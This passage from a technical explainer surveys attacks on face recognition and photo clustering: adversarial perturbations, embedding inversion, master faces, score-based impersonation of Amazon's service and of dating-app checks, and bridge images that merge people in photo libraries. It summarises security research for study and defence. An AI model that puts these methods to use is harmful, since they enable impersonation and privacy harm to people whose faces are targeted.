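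Naturally poor photographs also clustered together. Deng, Xiong and colleagues ran a face detector on WIDER FACE, a collection of difficult scenes, and again found a large cluster of unrecognisable faces that did not look alike. They found another in FDDB, a collection of news photographs. The centres of the DeepGlint and WIDER FACE clusters each lay only about 19 degrees from the FDDB centre. The cluster also appeared in networks with other loss functions, training sets and designs.

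Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) confirmed part of this in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, using real low-resolution photographs from the TinyFace collection. They measured each face's distance from the unrecognisable cluster and found that the faces fell into two groups. The group closer to the cluster consisted of faces that people also find hard to recognise.

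Nothing in the training explicitly pulled unrecognisable faces together, and the reason they cluster is still conjecture. Face detectors are trained on blurred and half-hidden faces, while recognition networks are trained mostly on faces clear enough for someone to label. A detector can therefore be confident about a face that the recognition network has no basis for identifying. Deng, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cluster forms because telling faces apart depends on fine detail, and they found similar clusters in networks that match pedestrians or clothing.

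### Why this causes both kinds of error

Suppose an album contains two photographs each of Anna and Ben, one clear and one badly blurred. The two blurred photographs lie close together, so the system may match Anna with Ben. Each blurred photograph lies far from the clear one of the same person, so the system misses both genuine matches. The two clear photographs are far apart, so the system does not confuse them.

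Deng, Xiong and colleagues measured these distances over ten training runs. Unrecognisable images were about as close to one another as photographs of the same person are, and about as far from recognisable faces as photographs of different people are from each other.

In the DeepGlint cluster, the average cosine distance was 0.39, a similarity of 0.61. If that is the average between pairs of images, a typical pair of strangers in the cluster would exceed the similarity thresholds of 0.30 to 0.45 that InsightFace gives for its own models. If it is the average distance from the centre, the average similarity between pairs would be 0.61², or about 0.37, within that range. The comparison is rough because thresholds differ between networks, but it suggests that false matches inside the cluster would be common.

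### Scoring how recognisable a face is

The cluster also provides a way to recognise unreliable images. Deng, Xiong and colleagues give each photograph a recognisability score:

e = 1 − (f_UI · f)

Here f is the photograph's embedding and f_UI is the centre of the unrecognisable cluster, both of length one. The score is therefore the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when f is at the centre and 1 when f is at a right angle to f_UI. Faces that scored below 0.6 were hard even for people to recognise.

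The cut-off is 0.60, chosen after testing on TinyFace, so a photograph fails if its embedding is within about 66 degrees of the centre. When comparing two photographs, the system returns "unsure" if either one fails. In a search, it reports no match if the probe fails.

On single photographs from IJB-C, a benchmark of celebrity pictures and video frames, the team counted every unsure pair as a non-match. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the FNMR fell from 45.40% to 18.85%. Refusing more pairs can reduce missed matches because the threshold is set to meet a chosen FMR. False matches between unrecognisable images of different people had forced the threshold to be very strict. Once the system refused those pairs, a looser threshold gave the same FMR and accepted more genuine matches. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the FNMR fell only from 7.14% to 6.73%.

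The score also helps when a system averages the embeddings of several photographs of one person. The team weighted each photograph by the square of its score, e², so one that scores 0.4 counts about a sixth as much as one that scores 1. The paper reports a 24% reduction in error at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, but the results vary widely by network. The FNMR fell from 12.62% to 9.29% with one network, from 11.40% to 6.27% with another, and only from 5.92% to 5.28% with a stronger model.

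Another test removed the part of each embedding that points towards the cluster:

f − (f · f_UI) f_UI

Once the results were rescaled to length one, simple averaging gave a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 6.44%, almost as good as the 6.27% from weighting on the same network. Much of the damage to the averages therefore seems to come from a single direction that unrecognisable images share.

Chai and colleagues' later index also depends on identity. It multiplies a face's cosine distance from the unrecognisable cluster by its distance from the nearest wrong person, then divides by its distance from the right person. The network learns to predict this number during training, so it can score new photographs without identity labels.

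### Adding such images on purpose

These experiments used images damaged by accident or by researchers studying image quality. None tested an attacker adding unrecognisable faces to someone else's album or gallery, so the likely effects of such an attack are inferred from where the embeddings lie.

If a photo app did not filter out poor-quality images, badly blurred photographs of many people would probably form one mixed group. That group would lie far from everyone's clear photographs, so it should not by itself cause the app to merge two people. The effect of milder damage is harder to predict. When Deng, Xiong and colleagues gradually corrupted photographs of eight celebrities, the embeddings moved from each person's own group towards a shared group of unrecognisable faces. Partly damaged images might therefore link a person's group to the unrecognisable one. The clustering test on 10,000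 DeepGlint faces used only one proportion of corrupted faces, 10%, so it doesn't show how few images an attacker would need.

An attacker who simply damages a face image has little control over whose face it matches. A blurred face may match other blurred faces, but matching a clear photograph of a chosen person takes a more deliberate method, such as embedding inversion, which reconstructs a face image from an embedding.

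Upside-down photographs are less certain to mislead face recognition than blurred ones. Deng, Xiong and colleagues included rotation among their image corruptions but did not give the angles, so it is unclear whether any of the faces were fully upside down. A system that aligns faces correctly would group an upside-down copy of a person's photograph with their other pictures.

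## How can an image be made to land at a chosen point in embedding space?

An attacker can bring an image's embedding close to a chosen person's by making many small, calculated changes to a real photograph, or by generating a new face from that person's embedding. Blurring a photograph also moves its embedding, but the attacker can't choose where it ends up.

### Perturbing a real photograph

Let x be the attacker's photograph, f the recognition network and t the embedding of the person to match. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of small changes to the pixel values, that minimises the squared distance

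|f(x + δ) − t|²

while no single change exceeds a limit ε. A computer can calculate the gradient of this distance, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it slightly would bring the embedding closer to t or push it away. The attacker nudges all the values in the helpful direction, trims any change larger than ε, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Each change can be small because an image has so many values to change. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632. Suppose that changing one value by one level, on the scale from 0 to 255, raises the cosine similarity by 0.00001. If every value is changed in the direction that helps, and the effects add up, the similarity rises by about 0.38. That could make a stranger match the target even if their embeddings started at a right angle, which is a similarity of 0, since InsightFace gives thresholds of 0.30 to 0.45 for its models.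 Random noise of the same size does much less, because its helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel out.

Someone who only wants to avoid recognition can instead maximise the distance from their own stored embedding. This is easier than impersonation because any point far enough away will work. Cloaking uses the same calculation to protect privacy. *Flux-Guard* (2026), for example, moves a person's photograph towards another identity.

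An attacker may also want one image to match two people, as a morph does. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025) trains a network to produce such perturbations. Training took more than five days, but the trained network takes a quarter of a second per image. In one test, Huang added a term that rewards similarity to the attacker's face. The average similarity to the attacker rose from 38.73 to 47.82 on a scale of 100, while the similarity to the target fell only from 56.09 to 53.36. The method often failed when the two people differed in sex or skin tone. Leroy and colleagues found that men's and women's faces occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so the perturbation probably has to move the embedding further when the sexes differ.

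### Why a perturbation can work on an unseen network

An attacker who can't inspect the target network has to calculate the gradient on a surrogate. The perturbation often transfers, probably because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs learn some of the same features. Changing those features moves the embedding in both networks. A perturbation doesn't transfer if it relies on features specific to the surrogate.

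Using several surrogates helps to keep the perturbation from depending on the quirks of any one network. When Huang trained the perturbation network with FaceNet alone, 69.47% of the images matched their targets on MobileFace, a network not used in training. Adding three surrogates with different loss functions raised this to 91.42%. Adding more surrogates with different designs and training for longer raised it only to 92.28%.

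Huang also compared several attack methods, using ten source faces and 100 target faces from LFW. The table shows how often the altered image matched the target on MobileFace and on three commercial services. The services' thresholds correspond to an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Structural similarity compares the altered image with the original and is 100% for identical images. Huang treats scores above 92% as visually similar.

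| Method | Structural similarity | MobileFace | Aliyun (threshold 69) | Tencent (threshold 50) | Face++ (threshold 69.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.5% | 7.1% | 0% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| FGSM | 90.2% | 64.8% | 5.0% | 21.1% | 27.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 97.6% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 67.2% |
| AdvFaceGAN | 94.0% | 99.2% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 89.8% |
| SiblingAttack | 59.5% | 99.1% | 82.0% | 85.2% | 92.0% |

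C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and it succeeded every time on the surrogate model but almost never on other models. FGSM takes a single gradient step. MI-FGSM takes many steps and carries some of each step's direction into the next, and its attacks transferred much better. SiblingAttack also uses gradients from a network that recognises facial attributes.

The comparison favours AdvFaceGAN somewhat, because it used several surrogates while the standard gradient methods used one. Small differences between methods also mean little with only ten source faces. The threshold had a clear effect. AdvFaceGAN succeeded in 88% to 95% of attempts at the services' looser settings, with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and in 77% to 90% at the stricter ones.

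Some images counted as successes may have matched the target even without the attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which makes its images with a diffusion model and three surrogates, also tested unaltered photographs. On average, 4.31% of them already matched the target, rising to 13.60% for one network on one collection. A 20% success rate would therefore be much weaker evidence that the attack works on that network than on one where almost no unaltered photographs match.

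### Visibility and compression

Perturbations that are harder to see usually transfer less well. Huang's figures imply a typical change of about 1 level per pixel value for C&W, 6 for AdvFaceGAN and 14 for SiblingAttack. People can easily notice SiblingAttack's changes. AdvFaceGAN partly avoids this trade-off because its training penalises changes that disturb the structure of the image.

Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards some fine detail, and resizing it blends neighbouring pixels. Either could remove part of a perturbation, and a change of about one level seems especially fragile. Huang's success rates don't measure how much of a perturbation would survive these steps. Huang also says the method currently works only on digital images, not on faces presented to a camera.

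### Generating a face from an embedding

*Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2016) inverts embeddings from a version of FaceNet that turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 128 numbers. Such an image has 150,528 pixel values, and fixing its embedding sets only 128 conditions on them. That leaves roughly 150,400 independent ways to change the image slightly without moving its embedding.

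A huge number of images therefore share each embedding, and most of them don't look like a normal face. Some contain fragments of faces at odd angles, and others look like random noise. When Zhmoginov and Sandler started from noise and minimised only the distance to the target embedding, they did not get a realistic face. They had to add a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and a guiding image that set the pose. Strengthening the penalty made the faces more recognisable to people but moved their embeddings further from the target.

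This method needed the network's gradients and hundreds or thousands of steps per image, though Zhmoginov and Sandler also trained a second network to produce a face in one pass. They judged the results by appearance and embedding distance and did not report how many of the images would pass a match threshold.

Later methods learn from pairs of photographs and embeddings, so they don't need gradients from the recognition network. Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model on 69,000 such pairs. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. This one also receives the embedding at each step, and it learns to use the embedding because doing so helps it predict the training photograph. Different starting noise gives different pictures of what should be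 the same person.

Kansy and colleagues tested the reconstructions on same-person pairs from standard benchmarks. They replaced one photograph in each pair with its reconstruction, which then had to match the other photograph. The table gives the share of pairs for which an ArcFace network correctly decided whether both images showed the same person. In AgeDB-30 the two photographs of a person are about 30 years apart in age, and in CFP-FP one shows the face in profile.

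| First image in each same-person pair | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 99.83% | 98.23% | 98.86% |
| NbNet, an earlier inversion network | 87.32% | 81.83% | 87.36% |
| Diffusion model | 99.20% | 94.53% | 96.13% |

Half of the pairs in LFW show different people, and the replacement doesn't affect them. If the threshold stayed the same, the 0.63-point drop on LFW means about another 1.3% of same-person pairs failed with the diffusion model's faces. For NbNet, the figure would be about 25%.

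The reconstructions also transferred to another network. Faces made from InsightFace embeddings scored 96.02% on LFW when FaceNet compared them, against 99.65% for real photographs. By contrast, a method that searched for images with the right FaceNet embedding scored 95.45% with FaceNet but only 82.43% with ArcFace. Searching for a small embedding distance on one network seems to find images that suit that network in particular, much as C&W does.

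In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) measured the pass rate directly, using 2,942 embeddings from LFW. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, 100% of the faces reconstructed from ArcFace embeddings passed the threshold, as did 99.63% of those from ElasticFace, a more recent network. This test was easier than Kansy's because each reconstruction only had to match the photograph its embedding came from.

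Inversion depends on the embedding being in the form the inversion model was trained on. When Osorio-Roig and colleagues divided each ArcFace embedding into eight blocks of 64 numbers and shuffled the blocks at random, only 4.62% of the reconstructions passed. But when they moved just two blocks, 88.96% still passed.

Compression is probably less of a problem for these faces than for perturbed photographs. Kansy and colleagues' model creates a 64 by 64 pixel image, which is too small to contain very fine detail, and a separate model that isn't given the embedding enlarges it. The match therefore can't depend on very fine detail.

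### Matching a target without repeated queries

An attacker who has neither the target's embedding nor the network can still learn something from a service's similarity scores. In earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker submitted an image, adjusted it based on the score and tried again, often thousands of times, which a service may notice. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, avoid this pattern by choosing all the comparison images in advance.

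The attacker compares the target's photograph with 100 fixed reference faces. Each score shows how far the target's embedding points in the direction of one reference, and together the scores give its approximate position relative to all 100. The attacker then embeds the references with their own network and combines those embeddings using weights based on the scores. An inversion model turns the result into a face. The method also needs the scores between the references to correct for their overlap, but the attacker has to collect these only once.

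The references can all share an attribute. If they are all women, the generated face usually looks like a woman too, even when the target is a man. Kim and colleagues explain this with a result from geometry. For a random direction in d dimensions and a slice of the space with k dimensions, the squared cosine between the direction and the nearest point in the slice averages k/d. With 100 references and an embedding of 512 numbers:

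√(100/512) ≈ 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees

Many verification thresholds accept two embeddings 64 degrees apart as a match. So if combinations of women's embeddings still represent women, then for almost any man there should be a woman's face that matches his.

In tests on Amazon's CompareFaces service, Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the generated face both matched the target and had the chosen attribute. They used thresholds of 0.8, the default, and 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

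| Test | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| LFW and FairFace targets, with scores | 67% to 94% | 0% to 14% |
| CelebA-HQ targets, with scores | 92% to 99% | 9% to 41% |
| CelebA-HQ targets, surrogate only | 22% to 63% | 1% to 7% |

The ranges cover different attributes and, in the first row, two inversion models. The scores clearly helped, since success was much lower when the researchers relied on transfer from a surrogate. The stricter threshold stopped most of the generated faces. This fits the geometry, because the method needs about d × τ² references to reach a cosine similarity of τ in d dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that is 46 references for a similarity of 0.30 and 104 for 0.45.

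Kim and colleagues also used faces generated from their own selfies as profile pictures on three dating apps. The apps' live checks accepted the researchers as the people in the pictures, even when the pictured face was of a different gender, though the method worked only partly on one app. This suggests that the generated faces can still match the researchers after ordinary uploading, but the researchers give no success rate for this test.

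The target can also be a picture of something other than a face. Kim and colleagues show a few generated faces that matched such pictures. In most systems, a face detector would reject the non-face picture before it reached the recognition network.

### Master faces

A master face is an image that matches many different people. Someone who doesn't know what an account's owner looks like could try a few master faces and hope that one matches. A random face matches a share of strangers equal to the FMR. A master face can match more because embeddings are unevenly spread and its own embedding lies where they are crowded.

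Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, first worked with embeddings alone. They took one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in LFW, computed dlib embeddings and divided them into nine clusters. For 91.63% of the embeddings, at least one cluster centre lay within a Euclidean distance of 0.6, dlib's recommended threshold.

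The centre of a group of faces in embedding space can match people who don't match each other. If a large group is spread evenly in many dimensions, the distance from the centre to a typical member is the distance between two members divided by √2. Strangers who are 0.8 apart would not match each other at a threshold of 0.6, but each would be only about 0.57 from the centre and so would match it.

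A cluster centre is a list of numbers, but an attacker has to submit an image, so Shmelkin and colleagues trained an inversion network to turn the nine centres into pictures. Dlib's detector found a face in only two of them, and even the best picture matched only about 2% of people. The network had worked well on embeddings of real photographs, so the centres, which are averages of embeddings, were probably too unlike its training data.

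The team then searched for master faces with StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. An evolutionary algorithm generated a batch of faces, counted how many people each matched, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. The best single face for dlib matched 22.43% of the 4,038 people used in the search and 21.56% of 1,711 others. To build a set of nine, the team removed everyone the first face matched, searched again among the rest, and repeated the process. The nine faces together matched 63.92% of LFW with dlib and about 44% with FaceNet and with SphereFace. The set of nine was tested on the same people used in the search, so it might match a smaller share of new people.

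The method matches far fewer faces on newer networks. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) applied it to MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Nine images matched 6% to 9% of LFW, still well above the average of at most about 0.9% that nine random faces would match.

Even ideal centres covered fewer people with these networks. On a more ethnically diverse collection, nine cluster centres covered 99.24% of people with dlib but 22.96% with one version of ElasticFace. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, which Friedlander and colleagues set so that the false match rate equalled the false non-match rate. This gave a false match rate of about 4% for dlib and 0.3% for ElasticFace, so dlib's threshold was much looser.

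Master faces also transfer poorly. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) found that faces made for one network worked about as well against another as the face of an impostor who makes no special effort.

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, get around this by using scores from the same commercial service that the target system uses. They work out how the embeddings lie relative to one another from the scores between pairs of photographs, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between towns without knowing which way is north. They then choose points that cover as many embeddings as possible and reconstruct a face for each point from the scores. Collecting the scores from Amazon's service cost about $100.

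The table shows how many people in LFW matched at least one of 30 random faces or 30 master faces.

| FMR | ElasticFace, random | ElasticFace, master | Amazon, random | Amazon, master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09% | 12.13% | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 1.69% | 0.29% | 0.82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.11% |

A stricter threshold shrinks the region around each master face in which other people's embeddings count as a match. For ElasticFace, lowering the FMR by a factor of 100 reduced coverage by a factor of 57. The master faces still matched more people than random faces did, but at the strictest setting both matched very few. Paik and colleagues' largest improvement, 9.5 times with five faces, is based on a coverage of 0.076%. LFW has 13,233 photographs, so this can't be more than about ten matches.

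Most of the master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men, but they also matched women and people who were not white, so a person could not tell whom a face matches by looking at it. Paik and colleagues suggest that the master faces look this way because of the reference faces, which they derived from a web collection that probably contains a disproportionate number of white men.

A small advantage per person matters more when a system searches a gallery. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the 30 master faces for Amazon's service matched 0.82% of people. If a gallery holds 100 people and their matches are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 faces matches someone is:

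1 − (1 − 0.00817)^100 ≈ 56%

With 30 random faces, the chance would be about 25%.

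## How can a few added images merge, split or hide groups of faces?

Clustering software groups faces by applying a fixed rule to the distances between their embeddings, and that rule largely determines how much harm one misplaced image can do.

### From distances to groups

Hierarchical clustering starts with every image as its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, until no two are closer than the threshold. Its variants differ in how they measure the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, and complete linkage uses the largest. Average linkage uses the average of all these distances, and median linkage uses the median. Two groups of ten images have 100 distances between them. Under single linkage, one distance below the threshold is enough to join the groups. Under median linkage, about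 half must be below it, and under complete linkage, all 100 must be.

Single linkage with a fixed threshold links every two images that match and groups all images connected, directly or through other images, as one person. The first and last images in a long chain may look nothing alike.

DBSCAN, a widely used density-based method, also counts each image's neighbors. An image with at least a set number of images within the threshold is a core point, and DBSCAN joins core points that lie within the threshold of each other. Any other image can join the group of a core point within the threshold, but it can't connect that group to another. Images with no core point within the threshold stay ungrouped.

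### How Immich and Apple Photos do it

PhotoPrism groups faces with DBSCAN, and Immich, another open-source photo manager, uses a modified version described in *Facial Recognition*. By default, a face is a core point if at least three faces, including itself, are within the threshold. For each new face, the software looks for similar faces in the library. If any of them already belong to a person, the new face joins the person of the most similar one. If none do and the new face is a core point, the software creates a new person. Any other face waits until the software has processed the rest of the batch. If none of its similar faces belongs to a person by then, it stays unassigned, as a stranger in the background might.

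Immich keeps the existing people when new photographs arrive, though a user can re-run the grouping on the whole library. The recommended distance threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7. The documentation doesn't name the distance measure, but cosine distance seems likely, since InsightFace's typical verification thresholds are 0.55 to 0.70 on that scale. A threshold that is too low divides one person into several, which the user can merge by hand, but one that is too high "can produce unsalvageable results". For large libraries, Immich's *Better Facial Recognition Clusters* recommends starting with a minimum of 10 or 20 faces and lowering it to 3 in stages, so that the first groups form around people with many similar photographs.

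In a strict first pass, Apple Photos compares each new face with the running average of the embeddings in each cluster. It may also compare upper bodies, but only among photographs from the same time and place, when people are probably wearing the same clothes. The second pass uses faces alone and joins clusters by median linkage, taking the median of a random sample of the distances when clusters are large. Apple reports that this method is at least as accurate as average linkage and needs about as much computation as single linkage.

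### How false matches add up

A library of 10,000 faces has about 50 million pairs, so a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 produces roughly 5,000 false links. If the library contains 500 people with 20 photographs each, every person has an average of 20 false links to other people. If these links were random, single linkage would put nearly everyone into one group.

A stricter threshold helps abruptly, because in a network of random links a very large connected group appears only once the average member has more than one link. For 500 people, that point is 250 links, which corresponds to a false match rate of about 1 in 200,000. At a rate of one in a million, there would be only 50 false links, and most people would keep a group of their own.

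In practice, false links tend to involve relatives and look-alikes rather than random pairs, so many of them connect the same few people and do less damage than this calculation suggests. DBSCAN offers little extra protection. If two people each have 20 similar photographs, nearly all of those photographs are core points, and one false link between them merges the two groups.

### A bridge between two people

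Someone who adds an image on purpose doesn't have to wait for a chance match. Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten photographs in a library. Each person's embeddings form a tight group, and the two groups are 90 degrees apart on the unit sphere, the average angle between strangers. The straight-line distance between the groups is √2, or 1.41. An embedding halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, at a distance of:

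√(2 − 2 cos 45°) ≈ 0.77

PhotoPrism's clustering threshold for arcface_r50 is 1.07. At that threshold, a single image with the halfway embedding matches every photograph in both groups, so single linkage merges Anna's and Ben's groups. An image that links two groups is called a bridge image. At the SFace threshold of 0.72, the halfway image is too far from both groups, but two images at 30 and 60 degrees from Anna can form a chain between them, because each step is then 30 degrees, a distance of 0.52.

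If the groups are θ degrees apart and the threshold corresponds to an angle of φ degrees, the number of bridge images needed is θ/φ, rounded up, minus one. For groups 90 degrees apart and a threshold of 42 degrees, 90/42 rounds up to 3, so two bridge images are needed.

Real groups are wider than this. In Deng and colleagues' ArcFace measurements, photographs lay about 28 degrees from the average for the person they showed. Most of that spread points neither towards the other group nor away from it, because the space has hundreds of dimensions. A typical photograph of Anna would then be 0.87 from the halfway image and 0.69 from the nearer image of the two-step chain. Both bridges would still work, but the two-step chain only barely.

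One image can connect more than two people. A space with 512 dimensions has room for many groups that are all at right angles to one another. An image equally close to n such groups has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them. For five groups that is 0.447, or a distance of 1.05, which is below the looser threshold of 1.07. One image could therefore merge five people at that threshold if their groups were tight, but at 0.72 it couldn't merge even two.

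Bridges also form by accident. Held, Beer and Seidl (*Chain-detection for DBSCAN*, 2019) note that a few stray points can connect separate DBSCAN groups. Partly blurred photographs could plausibly do this in a face library, because they move towards the shared cluster that Deng, Xiong and colleagues found. That cluster could then connect Anna's group to Ben's.

### Why the core-point rule doesn't stop a bridge

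At a threshold of 1.07, the halfway image has all twenty photographs as neighbours. It easily qualifies as a core point, as do the photographs, so DBSCAN merges the groups. In the two-image chain at 0.72, each bridge image has ten photographs of one person and the other bridge image as neighbours, so both bridge images are also core points.

The minimum number of faces starts to matter when the chain is long enough that some bridge images have no neighbours in either group. At a threshold of 0.45, or 26 degrees, the attacker needs three bridge images, and the middle one has only the other two as neighbours. Counting the middle image itself, that makes three faces, which is enough for Immich's default minimum but not for a minimum of five. Adding two near-copies of the middle image would bring the count to five.

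Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, demonstrated such chains on AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps by clustering. AnDarwin describes each app by a set of features and measures how many of them two apps share, as a fraction of all the features that either app has. If T is the lowest similarity that counts as a match, the number of added points needed to join two clusters is at most:

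(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

For T = 0.5 this gives two points. The formula holds when the minimum for a core point is two or three, because every point in a chain has a neighbour on each side. For a minimum of five, Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, space the points more closely so that each has two neighbours on each side. This replaces T with √T and raises the number of points to about five. The chain's two end points must also be core points, which may require adding a few more points.

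The test data contained 1,394 apps in 273 clusters. In a check for accidental merges, every chain joined only its two target clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer attribute this to the sparse feature space and suggest that in a denser one, unintended merges could make an attack easier.

Raising the minimum therefore makes bridging harder. But Immich also hides anyone with fewer faces than the minimum, so a library that requires 20 faces would leave out people who appear in only a few photographs.

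### Why median linkage resists

With median linkage, a single bridge image has little effect. Suppose the halfway image first joins Anna's ten photographs. Her group and Ben's now have 110 distances between them, of which 100 are about 1.41 and ten are about 0.77. The median is still 1.41, which is above the threshold of 1.07, so the groups stay apart.

The median falls only if the short distances outnumber the long ones, so the attacker needs more bridge images than Anna has photographs, eleven instead of one. Average linkage would require twelve bridge images. Complete linkage would never merge the two groups at this threshold, because the original photographs stay 1.41 apart however many images the attacker adds. Small groups are less safe under median linkage. If Anna had only two photographs, three bridge images could be enough, provided they joined her group before Ben's.

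The running average in Apple's first pass is also hard to move. Adding an image to a cluster of ten shifts the average by only 1/11 of the distance to that image, the next image shifts it by 1/12, and so on. Even if every added image lay as far from the average as the software allows, moving the average by twice that distance would take almost 70 images. These figures are calculated from Apple's description rather than from a test of the app, which also filters out faces that its network represents poorly.

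### What changes when each face joins the nearest person

Immich's incremental assignment also limits the damage. If Anna and Ben already exist as people in the library, Immich assigns a new bridge image to whichever of them has the most similar face. The two stay separate, but one of them gains a wrong photograph, which can lead to more errors. Once the bridge image is assigned to Ben, an unusual picture of Anna, perhaps in profile, will also go to Ben if the bridge image is its closest match.

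A full re-run removes this protection, at least in part. According to Immich, re-running the grouping on all photographs behaves like DBSCAN, which would merge Anna and Ben. The documented steps suggest that the result also depends on the order of the photographs. If the software processes the bridge image after some of Anna's photographs but before any of Ben's, it assigns the bridge image to Anna. It then matches Ben's first photograph to the bridge image and assigns that photograph to Anna too, along with the rest of Ben's photographs as it reaches them.

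If the software creates separate people for Anna and Ben before it reaches the bridge image, they stay separate. In a random order, the bridge image comes before all ten of Anna's photographs with probability 1/11, and likewise for Ben's. It comes before all twenty with probability 1/21. The chance of a merge would then be:

1/11 + 1/11 − 1/21 ≈ 13%

A true DBSCAN would merge them every time. The real software's result may fall between these two figures, because it searches for only a small number of matches per face and handles some unassigned faces in a nightly job.

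### Poisoning and obfuscation

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) proposed a general framework for attacks of this kind. The framework describes attackers by their goal, by what they know about the data, the features, the clustering algorithm and its settings, and by how many items they can add and how much they can alter them.

In the framework's narrow sense, a poisoning attack tries to spoil the grouping of everyone else's data as much as possible. The attacker chooses the added items to maximise the distance between the original grouping and the new grouping of the same original items:

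d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y is a table with a row for each item and a column for each group, where a 1 marks membership. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a table of pairs, with a 1 wherever two items share a group. Y′ describes the grouping after the attack. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so d is the square root of the number of entries that changed. Merging Anna and Ben puts 100 new pairs into the same group. Each pair appears twice in the table of pairs, so 200 entries change and d = √200, or about 14.

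An obfuscation attack hides the attacker's own items inside an existing group and tries to leave everything else unchanged. The attacker chooses a target grouping and alters the items to bring the clustering result as close to it as possible, while keeping the change to each item below a limit. In a photo library, poisoning would disrupt other people's albums, while obfuscation would file one person's pictures under someone else's name.

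DBSCAN can also hide a person without merging them into someone else's group. If their photographs are so scattered that none has enough neighbours to be a core point, they form no group. With a minimum of three, this would happen if no photograph of them had two other faces within the threshold.

### Attacks on single linkage

Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning on single-linkage clustering, assuming the attacker knew everything about the system. The attacker adds one point at a time. The candidates are the midpoint of the shortest link between each pair of neighbouring groups, and the attacker chooses the one that should change the grouping most. The table shows the three tests, each averaged over five runs.

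| Data | Original items | Most items added | Groups before | Groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two dimensions | 80 | 20 (20%) | 4 | 7 to 14 |
| Malware, described by six features | 475 | 25 (5%) | about 9 | about 20 to 25 |
| Handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6 | 990 | 10 (1%) | 3 | 100 |

On the digits, an attacker who controlled 0.2% of the data, about two images, raised the number of groups to 100, the most the test allowed. The attack scattered images of one digit over about 34 groups, and hardly any group contained two different digits.

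With single linkage at a fixed threshold, adding images can't split a group, because all the links between the original images remain. Bridges split groups in this experiment because the algorithm could choose a new number of groups after every addition. Once the bridges had connected the digits, the algorithm could separate them only by cutting at a much shorter distance, which split each digit's images into several groups. The researchers let the algorithm choose the number of groups that best matched the original grouping, which no real system could do because it wouldn't have the original grouping.

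In a later experiment with a fixed threshold, the groups merged. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. Like most face networks, Malheur scales its lists of numbers to length one. They set the threshold on half of 3,131 malware samples and attacked the other half. Adding 2% poisoned samples, roughly 30, reduced 40 groups to five, and adding 5% reduced them to one.

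The attack was weaker on a second collection, 657 newer samples from five malware families. The attacker could only switch features on, because removing any might have disabled the malware, so some bridges lay too far from the groups they were meant to connect. The damage was still large. Biggio and colleagues report a distance d of 250 and interpret it as 250 changed pairs, but their formula defines d as a square root, so the number would be 250²/2, or about 31,000 of the 54,000 pairs.

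Random additions had almost no effect on how the malware or the digits were grouped in any of these tests. Each random item became its own group, because a randomly placed point in a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to land between two groups.

To test obfuscation, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 and altered each one to bring it closer to the most similar 6. With a moderate change, the images still looked like 3s, but all of them joined the group of 6s, and the other groups stayed intact. With a larger change, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. The moderately altered images had linked the rest to the 6s, and altering them further broke those links. Someone might therefore need to alter only a few of their photographs to pull all of them into another person's group, a possibility the researchers left for later work.

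### Altering images that are already there

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, removed two of these assumptions. Their attacker alters existing items instead of adding new ones, and doesn't know the clustering algorithm but can submit a dataset and see the resulting groups. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates earlier alterations, favouring those that disturbed the groups most with the fewest and smallest changes. Each attack used 110 submissions.

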